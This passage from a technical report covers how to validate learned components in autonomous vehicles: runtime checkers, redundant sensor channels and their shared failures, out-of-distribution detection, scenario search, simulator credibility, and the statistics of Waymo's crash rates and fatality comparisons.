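2. **Collect versions of the component.** Use earlier training stages and deliberately weakened copies, so that quality varies, and leave the rest of the machine unchanged. With 30 versions, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.95.
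3. **Score each version offline.** Do this for each situation separately and try several metrics, including the longest run of misses. For steering and speed commands, calculate the path that the errors would produce. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) found that path errors tracked closed-loop success better than errors in the individual commands.
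4. **Run every version in the same closed-loop drives.** Include starts from off-centre positions and traffic that reacts. Repeat the drives, because results vary, and run some on a test track to check the simulator.
5. **Count the dangerous disagreements.** Suppose 12 of the 30 versions prove unsafe and 3 of those had passed offline. The metric missed a quarter of the unsafe versions, however high its correlation. Even if it misses none of 60 independent unsafe cases, the true share could still be about 5%.
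6. **Inject errors between the modules.** Vary their size and duration to find the point at which the machine becomes unsafe, and use it to set the offline pass mark.
7. **Confirm the result on new versions.** This guards against a lucky choice of metric.

If large offline errors reliably lead to unsafe driving, developers can use the offline error metric to reject bad versions before spending time on closed-loop tests. To skip closed-loop tests for versions that pass, they would need the metric to miss only a very small share of failures in every situation the machine will meet. They also have to measure the link between offline errors and unsafe driving again after changing the planner.

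## Adding monitors and backup channels

Even a well-tested detector will eventually miss someone, so designers add parts that keep the machine safe when the learned component is wrong. A monitor checks the component or the machine and can trigger a safe response, while a backup channel does the component's job by other means. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that such designs often aim to reduce how much engineers have to trust learned components. Engineers then have less to prove about the component, but they must also show that the added part works and rarely fails at the same time as the component.

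### A checker for the planner

Checking a path for collisions is much simpler than choosing one, so many designs let a simple checker veto a learned planner:

1. The planner proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The checker receives this path and the positions and speeds of nearby road users.
3. It predicts where they will be and tests whether the vehicle would hit any of them.
4. If the path passes, the vehicle follows it. If not, the vehicle switches to another path or brakes.

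*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes the Simplex architecture, in which the fallback is a second controller that follows simple rules that engineers can verify. *Mosaic* (2026) instead combines two planners. If its checker predicts that a proposal would cause an at-fault collision, the system discards it and tries the next best one. The checker in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) is stricter, requiring every proposal to include an emergency path that avoids everywhere other road users could be under worst-case assumptions.

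With a checker, engineers no longer have to show that every path the planner might produce is free of collisions. They still have to show that the checker's rule covers the hazard, that its input includes every relevant object, and that the fallback is safe and starts in time.

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, added a rule-based checker to a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving, and drove the combined system in San Francisco. The checker cut the planner's collisions by 95%. With the same reduction, a planner that crashes once every 1,000 hours on its own would still crash once every 20,000 hours.

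Engineers can also count a checker's correct, false and missed interventions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) defines an intervention as correct if the vehicle would otherwise have broken a safety condition that engineers set in advance. But an intervention changes what happens next, so nobody observes the collision it may have prevented. One remedy is to record simulated drives without the checker, then replay them with it switched on.

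### The checker's own perception

Critics object that the checker relies on the same perception it is meant to check. If the detector misses a person, the planner may choose a path through them, and a checker using the same list of objects will approve it. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) surveyed checker designs and found that this type cannot detect perception errors. It considers the design more suitable for slow vehicles in controlled surroundings, because a late detection at high speed may leave no safe path. Low speed helps a tractor if its detector reports a person late, but not if the detector misses the person entirely.

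Designers reply that the checker can have its own, simpler perception. It only has to detect whether something occupies the space ahead, not identify it as a cyclist or predict where the cyclist will go next. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), for example, describes a system that backs up its learned perception with a separate path using simpler, non-AI algorithms.

*Certified Control* (2021) proposes that the main system must give the monitor a certificate, which is evidence that the system's planned action is safe, in a form that a simple monitor can check. The paper applies this to obstacle detection with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

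A separate perception system resolves the objection only if it detects the people the main system misses, so engineers need to know how often both miss the same person.

### Two sensing channels

A car with two sensing channels might use a camera and a lidar:

1. Each sensor feeds its own detector, with no exchange of data between them.
2. Each channel tracks the objects it detects and checks whether the vehicle is keeping a safe distance.
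3. The vehicle brakes if either channel requests it.

If a vehicle brakes whenever either of two sensor channels reports an object, it will fail to brake when both miss the same object, and brake needlessly when either reports one that is not there. Designers keep the channels apart because, as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains, sensors whose data is all merged into one channel may cover the same area but are not independent.

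The probability that both channels miss an object is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera misses)

Suppose each channel misses 1 object in 10,000. If the misses are independent, the second factor is also 1 in 10,000, so both channels miss 1 object in 100 million. If the lidar shares 5% of the camera's misses, the result is

0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005

or 5 in a million, which is 500 times worse. The lidar then reduces the camera's misses by a factor of 20 instead of 10,000. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason.

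BMW's traffic-jam system uses three channels, based on camera, radar and lidar, and makes an emergency stop when at least two request it. In an example from Werling and colleagues, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. From these counts they estimate miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. Ignoring a tiny correction for all three failing together, the probability that at least two miss the pedestrian is

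(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 0.000011

Testing the complete system without using its internal structure would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

This hundredfold saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis. If something blinded two sensors at once in 1 encounter in 10,000, the system would fail about ten times as often as estimated. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case.

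Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, calculated that proving a low enough correlation between the channels' errors takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because shared misses are as rare as the system failures they cause. Counting shared misses to establish independence therefore saves little testing. Engineers also have to look for shared causes and test the channels together where those causes occur.

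### How often networks and sensors fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 when both used the same training data and 0.58 when each had its own. Using different network designs made almost no difference. For rare errors, a correlation of 0.58 would mean that each network makes about 58% of the other's errors. The researchers could train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but each network then became less accurate. These were simple tasks with frequent errors, so the figures do not apply directly to cars.

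Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested object detectors on images from a driving simulator. They counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. One detector made errors on about 19% of objects, and five different detectors all made errors on about 4%. If all five had an error rate of 19% and failed independently, they would all make errors on about 0.03% of objects. Giving one network images from five cameras mounted side by side was less effective, and it made errors in all five views for about 10% of objects.

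Their results for pairs also show that similar networks share more errors. The last column gives the highest possible rate of shared errors if the two detectors failed independently, calculated from the sum of their error rates:

| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Highest rate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (same family) | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
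| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Different sensors also miss some of the same objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same 187,544 objects in recorded road scenes. Of the objects within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7%, the lidar detector missed 15.6%, and both missed 5.2%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 2.9%.

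The difference looks small only because misses were common in this test. The lidar detector missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector missed. If two channels each missed 1 object in 10,000, and one still missed 28% of the objects the other missed, both would miss 28 objects in a million. That is 2,800 times the rate expected if their misses were independent. The study does not show whether the proportion stays the same when misses are rare. It also leaves out weather and light, which could affect both sensors at once.

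These results are a reason not to assume independence without evidence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which set out an influential rule-based checker, stated that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors, but the errors of the camera and lidar detectors in the 2026 study were correlated.

Faults elsewhere in the vehicle can also affect several channels. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays sensor data, and calibration errors that make objects appear in the wrong place while every sensor seems to be working. On a tractor, dust could obscure both a camera and a lidar, and tall maize could hide a person from both.

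### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Designers also try to recognise conditions for which the training data did not prepare the network, such as unusually thick dust. An out-of-distribution detector works as follows:

1. It receives the camera image or the values that the network calculates from it.
2. It calculates a score for how unlike the training data the input is.
3. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.
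4. The vehicle slows down, stops, switches to a simpler fallback or asks a person for help.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews what out-of-distribution detectors can contribute to a safety argument. During data collection, they can reveal gaps in the training data. During training and verification, they can find conditions in which the network is weak or overconfident, and developers can use the results as one criterion for release. In operation, they can provide evidence that conditions still match those assumed in the safety case. They can also reveal slow changes, such as crop growth, that call for retraining.

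A detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot show that the machine is safe, because an input's familiarity does not determine whether it is dangerous. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may trigger an alarm even though it does not affect the robot's task. Conversely, if the training data contain many images of tall grass, the detector may raise no alarm when the network mistakes a person crouching in the grass for vegetation.

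The review finds that inputs only slightly different from the training data are the hardest to detect. Two common techniques are comparing the answers of several networks and running a single network repeatedly with parts of it randomly switched off. The review accepts both for verification but rejects them for most safety-critical monitoring during operation.

Hodge and colleagues report few error rates and warn that results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples researchers choose for the test. In one of the better results they cite, a model trained on images and text recognised slightly unfamiliar images with over 90% accuracy, but the researchers had to supply the names of the unfamiliar categories, which nobody can do for everything a car might meet. Hodge and colleagues also stress that even 99% correct performance does not guarantee safety.

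The detector's speed also matters, because a car travelling at 108 kilometres per hour covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second. Very few papers in the review give running times, and even fewer give the longest time a detector might take. Without that maximum, engineers cannot show that the vehicle will respond before it reaches the hazard.

### Needless stops

A detector that checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of familiar images produces 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces this number less than one might expect, because successive frames are similar, and it delays the response to real danger. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make a system too slow and lead operators to distrust it.

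A needless stop in a field mostly just delays a tractor, but on a road it can cause a crash. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing is unsafe. If a checker's separate perception falsely detects an object, the resulting emergency stop makes the vehicle less safe than it would be without the checker.

The rule for combining channels determines which errors become more common. Suppose each channel misses 1 real object in 10,000 and reports a false object in 1 of 10,000 clear scenes. If all errors are independent, the rates are:

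| The vehicle brakes if | Missed objects | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels requests it | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 10,000 |
| Both of two channels request it | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| At least two of three request it | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |

The two-out-of-three rule keeps both rates low, but shared errors would raise them, as they do with two channels. BMW sets a separate safety requirement against unnecessary hard braking. In normal traffic, another channel drives the car comfortably, and the emergency channels act only if that channel does not respond enough.

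The planner can also avoid needless emergency stops by using only space that both the main and backup perception systems report as free. The car then plans around a falsely detected object instead of braking hard at the last moment. Hanselaar and colleagues note that this makes driving more cautious, and that the two perception systems may become less separate during development.

The Safety Shell runs several complete driving systems in parallel and checks each planned path against every system's perception. If one path becomes dangerous, the vehicle can switch to another system and continue driving. It makes an emergency manoeuvre only if no safe alternative remains and time is running out. In its designers' simulations, the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives and interrupted automated driving less often. However, the developer has to build and verify several systems that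 can each drive the vehicle, as well as the software that chooses between them.

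## Validating the whole road vehicle

A car can brake too late even if all its components pass their tests. The detector, planner and brakes may each meet their time limits on the bench, but in the finished car the messages between them might wait 0.3 seconds in queues that nobody timed. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car would travel another 4 metres before it began to slow. Tests of the complete vehicle reveal such delays. They also show whether a camera shakes on its bracket at speed, or whether sudden braking triggered by a monitor leaves the driver behind too little time to react.

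Other dangers come from combinations of events that no component requirement covers. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, in which a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi then pulled over to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a crash, and it was dangerous here only because someone was under the car.

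Some problems appear only in a fleet. When traffic lights went dark during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and jammed major intersections. A test of one car would have shown it stopping and waiting, but not the traffic jam that many stopped cars cause.

### Simulation, closed track and public road

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
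| Simulation | How the driving software responds to thousands of variations of an event, including ones too dangerous to stage | Whether real sensors, tyres and people behave as the simulator assumes |
| Closed track | How the real car performs in a staged event, with exact measurements | How often the event happens in traffic, or how the car copes with events nobody staged |
| Public road | How often the car crashes in real traffic | How it handles events too rare to have happened yet |

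On a closed track, testers can pull a dummy pedestrian into the car's path at the same moment in every run and measure how far from it the car stops. But each run takes time to set up, so track tests are better for checking selected simulation results than for measuring rare failures.

Road tests usually begin with a trained driver on board. If the driver takes over, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next. Driverless operation removes this uncertainty, but by then the public is exposed to the risk.

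### Finding scenarios

An hour of ordinary traffic may not challenge a driving system, so engineers write short scenarios around events that might. They first describe the event in words, such as "a car cuts in from the left". They then list its parameters and their ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 40 metres and a speed difference of up to 50 kilometres per hour. A test case fixes one value for each parameter.

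Many test scenarios come from crash reports, hazard analyses and recorded drives. But crash reports mostly describe human mistakes, and automated driving systems make different ones. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which automated cars crash or hand over control are routine for people.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, based their test scenarios on the driving software itself. They studied Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, whose planner assigns every moment to one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or turning right at a traffic light. They read the code to find 80 possible transitions between scenes, including staying in the same one, and combined these with 32 types of behaviour by another vehicle, drawn from the standard ISO 34502.

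The researchers ran 20,635 simulated tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, in which the car collided, got stuck or failed to complete its route. They traced these to 15 root causes and patched four of them, after which those problems disappeared. About 2.5% of the tests exposed a hazard, but the search deliberately targeted hazards, so this figure does not estimate how often Apollo fails on the road.

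### Searching the parameters

Even a single scenario has too many test cases to run them all. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. At three minutes a run, one computer would take almost seven months.

The simplest alternative is to choose values at random. Kim and colleagues instead used a guided search:

1. The program starts with copies of one scenario.
2. It changes the other vehicle's behaviour slightly in each copy.
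3. It runs each copy and scores how close the car came to a hazard.
4. It keeps the copies with the highest scores and repeats the process.

Reinforcement learning is a more elaborate method, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes to the traffic tend to cause failures. In an influential experiment, researchers combined it with a search that optimizes for several goals at once, and reported that the combination outperformed both random generation and the search alone. When other researchers repeated the experiment under the same settings but removed a distortion in the collision measurements, reinforcement learning no longer outperformed random generation.

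They suspected two causes: the program's rewards conflicted, and its learning algorithm had to sort continuous quantities, such as distance, into coarse steps. A redesigned version without these weaknesses did outperform random generation. Reinforcement learning can therefore be useful in testing, but any claim that a search method works well needs a comparison with random tests under the same definition of a collision.

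A newer approach predicts where a failure is most likely and focuses the simulation time there. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in drives that ended without a failure. For example, if a slow car crosses just behind the test car, a slightly faster one might have hit the test car.

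Foresee first finds the road users that came close to the test car. It checks whether their paths crossed the test car's path, or would have come dangerously near it after a small change in the test car's speed or direction. It then ranks the risky moments, cuts out a few seconds around each and runs variations in which it replaces the nearest road user with another model or changes that vehicle's steering.

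In 34,416 simulations, Foresee found 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and was 1.4 times as fast. Compared with choosing moments at random, it found 129% more failures and was 2.5 times as fast. Combining it with DriveFuzz, a tool that varies whole scenarios, exposed up to 94% more failures.

These figures are for collisions in a simulator, some of which may have been unavoidable. Foresee can give the nearest vehicle any steering angle that the simulator accepts, so that vehicle may swerve into the test car too late for any driver to react. Foresee checks that each variation is physically possible, but engineers still have to judge whether it is likely and whether a good driver could have avoided the crash.

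### What a coverage figure measures

Developers often report test coverage, but the figure means little unless they also state what it is a percentage of. Kim and colleagues' tests ran 84% of the functions in Apollo's planner and covered 63% of the decisions in its code. However, the evaluation used only about 30 of the 80 scene transitions, and none that involved a yield sign or parking, partly because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary details.

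High parameter coverage can also be misleading. In the example with 100,000 combinations, fewer than 200 well-chosen runs can include every pair of values, so testers could report 100% coverage of pairs after trying less than 0.2% of the combinations. Testing pairs is a sensible way to find failures that depend on two conditions, such as rain and a short gap, but it may miss a failure that also requires a motorcycle.

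Neither figure shows how much of real driving the scenarios represent. Engineers can estimate this from recorded drives with the Good–Turing formula:

share of future events of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / events recorded

If engineers sort 10,000 recorded conflicts into types and 150 of the types occur only once, about 1.5% of future conflicts will be of a type not yet in the collection. This estimate holds only if future driving is in similar conditions, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide the types. It does not measure how dangerous the missing types are. UN rules on automated driving have their own coverage requirements, which form part of the manufacturer's safety case.

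### Showing that a simulator is credible

Simulated results count as evidence only as far as the simulator matches the real car in the respects that matter for safety. Engineers can check this as follows:

1. They list what the safety claim depends on, such as stopping distance and the distance at which the car detects a pedestrian.
2. They measure each of these on the real car and in the simulator.
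3. They recreate track tests in the simulator, with the same positions and speeds, and compare the results.
4. They include tests that the car only just passes or fails, because easy tests will agree even if the simulator is poor.
5. They convert the remaining difference into a safety margin.
6. They limit their claims to the range of conditions they compared.

Suppose that in 20 pairs of braking tests the real car stops on average 0.4 metres later than the simulated one, and that the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a one-sided 95% prediction limit for the next test is

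0.4 + 1.73 × 0.5 × √(1 + 1/20) ≈ 1.3 metres

The engineers should therefore count a simulated run as a pass only if the car stops at least 1.3 metres from the pedestrian. If all 20 tests took place on dry asphalt, this margin does not apply to a wet road.

Camera images are harder to reproduce in simulation than braking. In Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella's experiment with a small car, the offline steering test gave no false alarms in 36 normal simulated drives but 9 in 36 normal physical ones, and it missed 2 of 36 failures in each setting. Simulator results alone would therefore have given about the right rate of missed failures but far too low a rate of false alarms. The size of this gap may be different for a full-sized vehicle.

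Some simulators estimate a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) simulates continuous, realistic traffic instead of separate scenarios. In about 6,000 runs, the planner of the open-source system Autoware Universe crashed once every 240 miles, or 0.00416 times per mile. This rate is about 2,000 times the paper's figure for an average human driver.

The paper treats this result as evidence that the simulator can estimate crash rates. A stronger test would compare the simulated and real crash rates of a vehicle whose rate on real roads is already known. The simulation also did not test a complete vehicle, because the simulator gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects and states of the traffic lights. With real perception, the crash rate would probably be higher still.

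### The mileage calculation

Public roads avoid the problem of realism, but serious crashes are so rare there that measuring their rate takes an enormous distance. Suppose crashes of a certain kind happen independently at a constant average rate of r per mile. The probability of none in n miles is then

P(no crash) = e^(−r × n)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which n miles without a crash would have a probability of only 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives r × n = −ln(0.05), which is about 3. The upper bound is therefore

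r ≈ 3 / n

After 30 million miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the death rate is below 1 per 10 million miles. That limit is still about nine times the US average.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this reasoning to work out how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. They started from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

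The requirement has hardly changed since then. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimates a fatality rate of 1.10 for 2025 in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), which puts the requirement at 273 million miles. Its latest figure, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles. The full-year figure is the better basis because the rate tends to be lower in the first half of the year, as it was in 2025, at 1.05.

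The choice of region matters more than the choice of year. Arizona's estimated 2025 rate of 1.50 would require 200 million miles, and Massachusetts' rate of 0.57 would require 526 million. A fair comparison uses the rate for the roads where the automated cars drive.

These distances also assume that nobody dies. Each death raises the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles:

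| Deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Testing for less severe outcomes takes far less driving because they are more common. Human drivers in Waymo's cities are involved in 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, so 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough. For crashes with injuries of any severity, the human rate is 3.77 per million miles, so less than a million miles without one would be enough.

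The calculation treats all the miles as driven by the same system, although developers change their software frequently.

### Crash data from driverless fleets

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The 95% intervals below follow from Waymo's numbers of crashes, treating the human rate as exact:

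| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The figures for Waymo come from crash reports that federal rules require, and include crashes that other drivers caused. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and cover passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

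Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's record contains only its own cars' miles, so it should be compared with the rate of one per 100 miles. Comparing it with one per 200 miles would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury-crash rate accordingly. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

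San Francisco has a large influence on the total. It accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers, because human drivers there have more than three times the injury crash rate of those in Phoenix. In the other four areas together, Waymo's cars still had 73% fewer injury crashes than expected with human drivers, about 128 instead of 471.

Results for single cities can mislead when few crashes are expected. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles its cars drove there. By the rule of 3, the data are compatible with a rate more than 50% above the human one. In Los Angeles, where about 10 were expected, the absence of serious crashes is strong evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than the human one.

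The benefit varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. These 88 made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

*Rise of the machines*, an independent study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind only 40% less often, in crashes over which a driving system has less control.

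The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers. They read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The 95% interval for that reduction is about 59% to 75%, allowing only for chance in Waymo's count. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

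IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also shows that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though on little data. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but for injury crashes alone and over a longer period. The reduction for a single city thus depends heavily on which crashes researchers count.

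Insurance claims provide another check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety systems, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re led the comparison in collaboration with Waymo.

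Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, using data from all companies that report crashes. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of these companies' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the cars probably handle intersections relatively well. But a company's cars could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers and still crash twice as often.

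### Outside criticism

In January, six months before the IIHS study, Liu told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of automated vehicles' safety. The study answers part of that objection, but it still relies on crash reports written by the companies and on Waymo's own mileage figures. IIHS considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, and its researchers say they can't keep reading every report as the number of crashes grows.

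Liu also objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's comparison leaves motorways out of the human figures too, so it is reasonably fair for the streets it covers, but it provides no evidence about motorways or snow, which is rare in these cities. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage do not record it.

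Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its stronger argument is that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that the reduction in airbag deployments is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

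Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety claims should account for the remote staff who help the cars in confusing situations. An independent audit found that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry practice, but the full extent of the help is not public. The crash rate therefore reflects both the cars and their remote staff. If a company expanded its fleet without hiring more remote staff, the past rate might no longer apply.

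Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Such incidents count towards crash rates only if a car hits somebody.

### Severe and fatal crashes

Waymo's cars had 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, which is a strong result despite the small number of crashes. The classification depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a crash as unknown if it cannot obtain one. Even if three serious crashes were missing for this reason, Waymo's rate would still be about 90% below the human rate.

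Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes after about 127 million miles, or about one per 64 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that this rate is worse than the US average of about one death per 80 million miles.

Two events are too few to support that comparison. The 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a range that extends far below and far above the human average. The two figures also measure different things. A two-car collision that kills one person adds one death to the national total but appears in the records of both cars, so dividing deaths by everyone's miles understates how often an average driver is involved in a fatal crash.

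The two fatal crashes happened in San Francisco and in Tempe, near Phoenix, so they are presumably among the three serious crashes in Waymo's data. If so, the large reduction in serious crashes comes mainly from avoiding non-fatal injuries, and we cannot assume that deaths have fallen by the same proportion.

The cause of a death can also be hard to assign. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so a similar crash in one of its five comparison areas would count against its cars.

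At the national rate, 271 million miles of driving would lead to about three deaths, so even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would be just short of the 273 million miles needed. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. At the 2025 rate, human drivers would have 22 deaths over that distance, and a fleet with 14 or fewer could show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo added about 92 million miles in its four older areas in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would take more than nine years to reach 2 billion, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

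Until then, evidence on deaths has to come partly from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its driving system in place of one of the drivers. When the system replaced the driver who had started the chain of events, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of them. These simulations suggest that the system could prevent many deaths, but they cover only crashes that people caused and leave out any fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

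## Dealing with behaviour that varies between runs and versions

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles came from a succession of software versions, so its crash rate is an average across them rather than a measure of the current one. On a smaller scale, a car may pass a simulated drive once and crash when testers repeat it. People call both problems non-determinism, along with several others that have different causes and remedies.

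### Where the variation comes from

A trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same image, but it can still seem erratic because a camera never produces exactly the same image twice. Suppose a detector reports a person when its confidence is at least 0.50. If a few pixels are slightly darker in the next frame, its confidence might fall from 0.501 to 0.499, and it would stop reporting the person.

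The computer can also cause results to vary, because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and the order of the additions may change between runs. Rounding makes the result depend on that order. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The differences inside a network are usually tiny, but they can still move a confidence score across a threshold.

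A message between two parts of the system may also arrive later in one run than in another. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) counts such delays among the causes of flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on another even though nobody has changed anything.

Engineers can remove some kinds of variation by design:

| Source of variation | Can engineers remove it? | Main cost |
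|---|---|---|
| A fixed network that reacts sharply to small input changes | Only partly, for example by combining several frames | Slower reactions |
| Parallel arithmetic and timing | Mostly, by fixing the order of calculations and the schedule | Slower computing or a more powerful computer |
| A planner that draws candidate paths at random | Yes, by fixing the random seed | Tests no longer show the other paths it could have drawn |
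| A simulator | Yes, in some simulators | Often simpler scenes or slower runs |
| Retraining | Only if the data and software stay exactly the same | Slower training |
| Learning during operation | Yes, by switching it off | Improvements wait for the next release |

A random seed is the number from which a program generates all its random choices. Fixing it helps engineers reproduce a failure, but it does not make a planner safer. Suppose a planner draws 20 paths, and each has a 30% chance of avoiding an obstacle. The probability that all 20 fail is 0.7²⁰, or about 8 in 10,000. With a fixed seed, the planner fails in the same scenes on every run, but in about as many scenes as before.

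Components that learn during operation are the hardest to test. If a tractor adjusted its detector every night, it would start work each morning with an untested detector. Developers can avoid this by collecting data from their machines, retraining centrally and releasing a version that doesn't change in use. European machinery law also singles out safety components whose behaviour keeps evolving in use.

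### Simulators that change their verdict

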